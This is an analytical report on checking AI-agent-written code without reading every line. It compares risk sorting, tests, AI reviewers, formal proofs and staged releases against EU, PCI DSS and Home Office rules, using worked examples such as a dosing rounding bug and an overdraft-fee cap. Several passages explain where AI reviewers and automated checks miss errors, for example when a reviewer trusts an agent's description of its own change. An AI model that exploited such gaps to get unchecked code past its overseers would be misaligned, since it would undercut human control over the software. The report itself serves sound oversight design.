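The reply is right that many firms would be defending a standard they never met. An organisation can check this by counting how often, in its records from before it used AI, a reviewer's comment led to an important correction. If that happened in one change in 200, reading every line probably wasn't what kept its systems running.

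Reviewers could probably get away with skimming 150 lines in five minutes because a colleague had already spent a day thinking about them and would be embarrassed if they failed. When an agent writes the code, a person may never do that thinking, and the five-minute skim is then the only human attention the change receives. A firm that has handed the writing to agents may therefore be using shallow review as its first check, when it was tolerable only as a second.

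## Alternatives to reading every change

If engineers only have time to skim most AI-written code, a firm may do better to have them read a small part of it closely and check the rest in other ways. Proposed substitutes range from sorting changes by risk to mathematical proof. They fit the view of some financial officials that firms should assign responsibility for a whole process instead of relying on people to check each output. But each substitute misses particular kinds of error, and firms still need approval where a rule requires it.

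### Sorting changes by risk

One alternative is for people to read only the changes that affect payments, drug doses, access to systems or eligibility for benefits. Everything else goes live if it passes its tests. A firm can automate the sorting by listing the sensitive folders in its code and requiring human review of any change to them.

A folder name can be a poor guide to what the code does, however. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to tidy up how its website displays patients' weights, and the agent edits a function to round them to the nearest kilogram. The function is in a folder called "display", so nobody reads the change. But the program that calculates drug doses uses the same function. A premature baby who weighs 1.4 kilograms now counts as 1 kilogram and gets a dose 29 per cent too low.

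The hospital could reduce this risk by sorting changes by which programs depend on the changed code. A tool can list every program that calls the function, including the dosing program. The connection would be harder to find if the website saved the rounded weight in a database and the dosing program read it from there the next day.

A firm could also sort changes by complexity. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on human-confirmed bugs and found that the reviewers did worse on large changes and changes that mixed file types. The odds of catching a bug were about 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the changed lines. The researchers advise developers to put more effort, both human and automated, into reviewing complex changes. That makes sense for finding bugs, but complexity doesn't measure harm. Changing one digit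 of an interest rate is simple, but it could affect every borrower.

Whichever method a firm uses, it can check the sorting by having people read a random sample of the changes it classed as low-risk. If five changes a week are wrongly classed as low-risk, a 5 per cent sample has a 23 per cent chance of including at least one of them in a given week, and about a 95 per cent chance over 12 weeks.

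EU financial rules probably let a bank choose which changes people read, since Article 16 lets it match the level of testing to how critical the system is. But Article 17 requires independent approval of every change, and the European Commission says in the preamble that changes carry risks "regardless of their scale". PCI DSS accepts automated review of any change, so an organisation may reserve human readers for the riskiest ones. The Home Office standard has no low-risk category, so a qualified person there has to approve even a spelling correction if AI helped with it.

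### Tests and automated analysis

Tests are the main safeguard for changes nobody reads, and coding agents now write many of the tests too. If an agent misunderstands the task, its tests will contain the same misunderstanding.

Suppose a council offers free bus passes to residents from their 60th birthday, but the request to the agent says "over 60". The agent writes code that grants a pass if the resident's age is greater than 60, and two tests, which check that a 61-year-old gets a pass and that a 60-year-old does not. Both tests succeed, but the council wrongly refuses everyone who is 60.

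The usual ways of judging tests would not reveal this. A coverage report would show that the tests had run every line. Engineers can also break a program on purpose to see whether its tests fail. If they changed "greater than" to "less than", the test with the 61-year-old would fail, so the tests would seem adequate.

Programmers call this kind of mistake a logic bug. The program runs normally but breaks an often unwritten rule about how it should work. According to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a scanner would not flag a 60-year-old paying for the bus. The company tried four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best.

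In property-based testing, a tool generates many inputs, rather than relying on a few chosen examples, and checks that a general property holds for all of them. One such property is that nobody who qualifies for a pass today should stop qualifying tomorrow merely because they are a day older. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that infers such properties by itself. They used it to find bugs in widely used packages such as NumPy and Pandas, and validated the results extensively by hand before reporting them. Testing the property about age would not catch the error in the council's code, which is consistently wrong by a year.

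The council could avoid the mistake by having someone from the bus pass team write down a few cases and their right answers before the agent starts. One case would be a resident who turns 60 today. The agent should not be able to edit the cases. EU banks have a legal reason to work this way, because Article 16 directs them to have the relevant business function approve a system's requirements, and to design tests that verify whether the system performs as intended. Tests that only repeat the agent's reading of a request are weak evidence that it does.

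### Review by a second AI

A reviewing AI reads a proposed change, looks through the rest of the code if needed, and lists the problems it finds. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 give very different impressions of how well this works.

| | *CR-Bench-v2* | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 174 changes to open-source Python projects | 1,000 changes to open-source projects in five languages, and 800 to one company's private code |
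| Bugs the best AI found | About 33% | 71.9% of those in open-source projects, within its first five findings |
| Best-performing models | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini | Claude Opus 5 |

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested older models, which explains part of the gap. The benchmarks must also differ in difficulty or scoring, because GPT-5.4, released before Opus 5, still found about 54 per cent of the open-source bugs in the other study. Progress has been quick. Yang and colleagues measured a rise from 47.7 to 71.9 per cent between Anthropic's February and July models.

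The result on private code, where detection fell by up to 25.5 per cent, matters more to a bank because its own code is probably more like the private projects than the open-source ones. Only 23 per cent of bugs in the private projects were visible in the changed lines, against 46 per cent in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of the project, of other files or of what happens when the program runs. A bank would therefore do better to test an AI reviewer on past bugs from its own code than to rely on a published score.

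False alarms are harder to measure, because a comment that misses the known bug may still be worthwhile. Pereira and colleagues therefore counted the share of comments that were useful in any way. This share was 78 per cent for Google's Gemini Code Assist, but the tool found only 8 per cent of the known bugs. A team that judged it by its useful comments would badly overestimate how many bugs it finds. GPT-5-mini found about as many bugs as GPT-5.2, but its share of useful comments was 17 percentage points lower.

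AI does better when it looks only for serious security flaws. In an update on its Glasswing security project, Anthropic reported that reviewers, mostly from independent firms, had assessed 1,752 suspected flaws that its model rated high or critical, and that 90.6 per cent were real. The reviewers still had to identify the 165 false alarms. According to Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026), the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to verifying, sorting and patching them.

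Ordinary code review has a similar bottleneck. Opus 5 produced about six findings per change, so the bank with 600 changes a week would receive about 3,600 findings. At two minutes per finding, these would take its engineers 120 hours, compared with 300 hours to read all the code.

**Correlated errors.** A firm might add a second AI reviewer to catch bugs that the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer, working alone, would miss 28 of 100 bugs. If their mistakes were unrelated, the second would catch about 20 of the 28 bugs the first had missed, leaving about eight.

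Now suppose both reviewers learned the same misconception about how a payment system handles refunds, and it causes each of them to miss the same 20 of their 28 bugs. Both will miss those 20, plus perhaps one other by coincidence. Adding the second reviewer then reduces the number of missed bugs from 28 to 21, although each reviewer is as accurate as before.

People and AI also make correlated errors, though less strongly correlated ones. Human reviewers had caught half of the open-source bugs that Yang and colleagues used and missed the other half. Opus 5 missed 20 per cent of the first group and 36 per cent of the second, so the bugs that people missed were also harder for the AI. Together, the human reviewers and Opus 5 would have caught 82.1 per cent of the bugs. If the AI's misses had been spread evenly across both groups, the combined figure would have been about 86 per cent.

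These figures come from combining separate reviews, and people may behave differently once they have seen the AI's comments. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study of expert developers in which AI-generated reviews led them to find more minor problems, but did not increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time.

Two AI reviewers may make less similar mistakes if their models come from different companies. What a reviewer reads also matters. Yang and colleagues found cases in which AI reviewers relied on misleading descriptions or comments in the code. If a coding agent writes that its change "applies the over-60 rule correctly", the reviewer may check the code against that description and find nothing wrong. Giving the reviewer the council's published policy would help more than adding a second review by the same model.

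Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should help people but should not decide which changes to accept. The Home Office's rule and the safest reading of EU law also leave approval to people, although PCI DSS is more permissive about security reviews.

GitHub's *Generative AI-enabled compliance for software development*, an early proposal from a company that sells such tools, suggested that AI review could help separate duties. It quoted a passage from PCI DSS about a developer with one account for development and another for production. That passage supports keeping the two environments apart, but it does not show that an AI reviewer is independent of the developer who configured it.

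### Machine-checked proof

Testing shows that a program works for the inputs tried, while formal verification uses mathematics to show that a stated property holds for every input the statement covers. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step, so nobody has to read the proof or trust whoever wrote it. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that this suits AI well because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the AI has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review the code.

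Until recently, formal proofs about software took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

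The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for failures. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs exit normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Fuzzing could never establish this, because there are far too many possible inputs to try.

The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. The guarantee assumes that the program does one thing at a time, and it relies on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. It does not cover hardware faults or problems caused by parts of a program running simultaneously.

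The proof also does not show that the libraries give correct answers. A program that calculated every customer's interest as zero would never crash, so it could pass the same kind of proof. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore wants people to name the verified properties instead of calling software "formally verified".

According to *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), one of two things a proof checker cannot judge is whether the mathematical model matches the real program. In one benchmark the paper cites, AI-written models of existing systems were almost perfect in syntax but matched the code only about 46 per cent of the time. Anthropic and Theorem avoided much of this problem by proving properties of the compiled program itself, though people still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux.

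The other question is whether the property being proved is the one people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus, who write for a company that sells verification, give the example of the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). An AI tool translated this into formal language but specified that *x* was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false statement became provable. They also cite an agent whose formal statements were valid code 89.5 per cent of the time but faithful to the original only 60.5 per cent of the time.

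Someone who understands the purpose of the program therefore has to read the property and its assumptions. This may take far less time than reading the code, but few people know both formal logic and the rules the program applies, such as when a carer loses her allowance.

None of the rules on code mentions proof as a substitute for approval. A proof could serve as part of a bank's static testing, but Article 16 also requires dynamic testing, in which the program runs. For medical device software, a manufacturer could reasonably offer a proof as evidence that one part of a program meets its acceptance criteria.

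### Gradual release and rollback

A firm can also limit the damage from errors that its checks miss by releasing the new version in stages. It first gives the version to perhaps 1 per cent of users and compares their results with everyone else's. If errors rise above a set limit, the system automatically restores the old version.

This works well for a website. If a shop's new checkout page fails for one customer in three, the error rate jumps within minutes and the old page returns. Most affected customers can try again.

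A wrong benefit decision produces no such signal. Suppose an agency runs 2,000 benefit renewals through new code, which wrongly refuses ten people. The agency would normally refuse about 160, and chance alone can easily move that number by a dozen, so 170 refusals would not trigger a rollback. Restoring the old code would not restore the ten people's payments. An official would have to find them and reverse each decision, possibly after they had missed the rent. In a hospital, rollback could protect the next patient from a tenfold overdose but could not help a patient who had already been injected.

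For decisions like these, it is safer to run the new version alongside the old one without letting it affect anyone. Staff can then examine the cases where the two versions produce different decisions. The agency would have a list of ten people rejected only by the new version, which an official could check in an afternoon.

The approvals that the Home Office and EU law require must still come before a gradual release, because even the first 1 per cent of users depend on the new code. A rollback plan helps an EU bank meet its duty to have fall-back procedures. But the European Commission expects financial firms to test in production only in exceptional circumstances, with a justification and the required approval, so a bank should not treat its first customers as its main test.

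### A change to overdraft fees

Suppose an EU bank charges €6 for each day an account ends overdrawn. From March 2027 it will charge each customer no more than €30 a month. The manager in charge of overdrafts writes a request to "cap overdraft fees at €30 a month", and an engineer passes it to an AI agent. The agent applies the cap to each account instead of each customer, so someone with two accounts, each overdrawn for ten days, will pay €60 instead of €30.

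Under Article 17, the manager requests the change, the engineer implements it and a separate release team approves it, whichever kind of check the bank chooses. Besides the usual documents describing the change and how to reverse it, the bank has to log change management events and protect those logs from tampering. The table shows what each approach would add.

| Approach | What a person approves | Record for the auditor | Would it catch the mistake? |
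|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by risk | A second engineer reads and approves the code because it affects fees | The risk class and the reason for it; the reviewer's name and comments; the version reviewed | Yes, if the reviewer knows that the cap is per customer |
| Tests | The manager approves a list of example customers and the correct fees | The signed list and the test results for the released version | Only if an example customer has two accounts |
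| Second AI | An engineer decides what to do about each finding | The model used, its instructions, its findings and the reason for dismissing any of them | Perhaps, if it has the full policy as well as the request |
| Proof | The manager approves the property in plain language, and a specialist confirms that the formal version matches | The property, its assumptions and the checker's result | No, if the property is "no account pays more than €30 a month" |
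| Gradual release | The release team approves the stages and the limits that trigger a rollback | Which customers had the new version and when; the measurements; any rollback | Probably not |

The proof would be valid, because no account pays more than €30. Gradual release would probably miss the mistake, because the customer with two accounts used to pay €120 and now pays half that. She is unlikely to complain, and monitoring for a rise in complaints or fees will detect nothing.

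A trial run on February's accounts would be a better check. EU rules generally require the bank to anonymise, pseudonymise or randomise customer data before storing it in a test environment. The bank could replace names with codes but keep each customer's accounts linked, then calculate the new fees and list every customer who would pay more than €30. The list should be empty, so if it contains hundreds of people who would pay €60, the manager can see that something is wrong without reading any code.

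The auditor would want to see that list, the name of the person who checked it, and evidence that the bank corrected the code and repeated the run before the release team approved the change. If the bank skipped the trial and discovered the mistake in September, it could use its release records to identify which customers had the faulty version, but it would still have to recalculate six months of fees and refund the difference.
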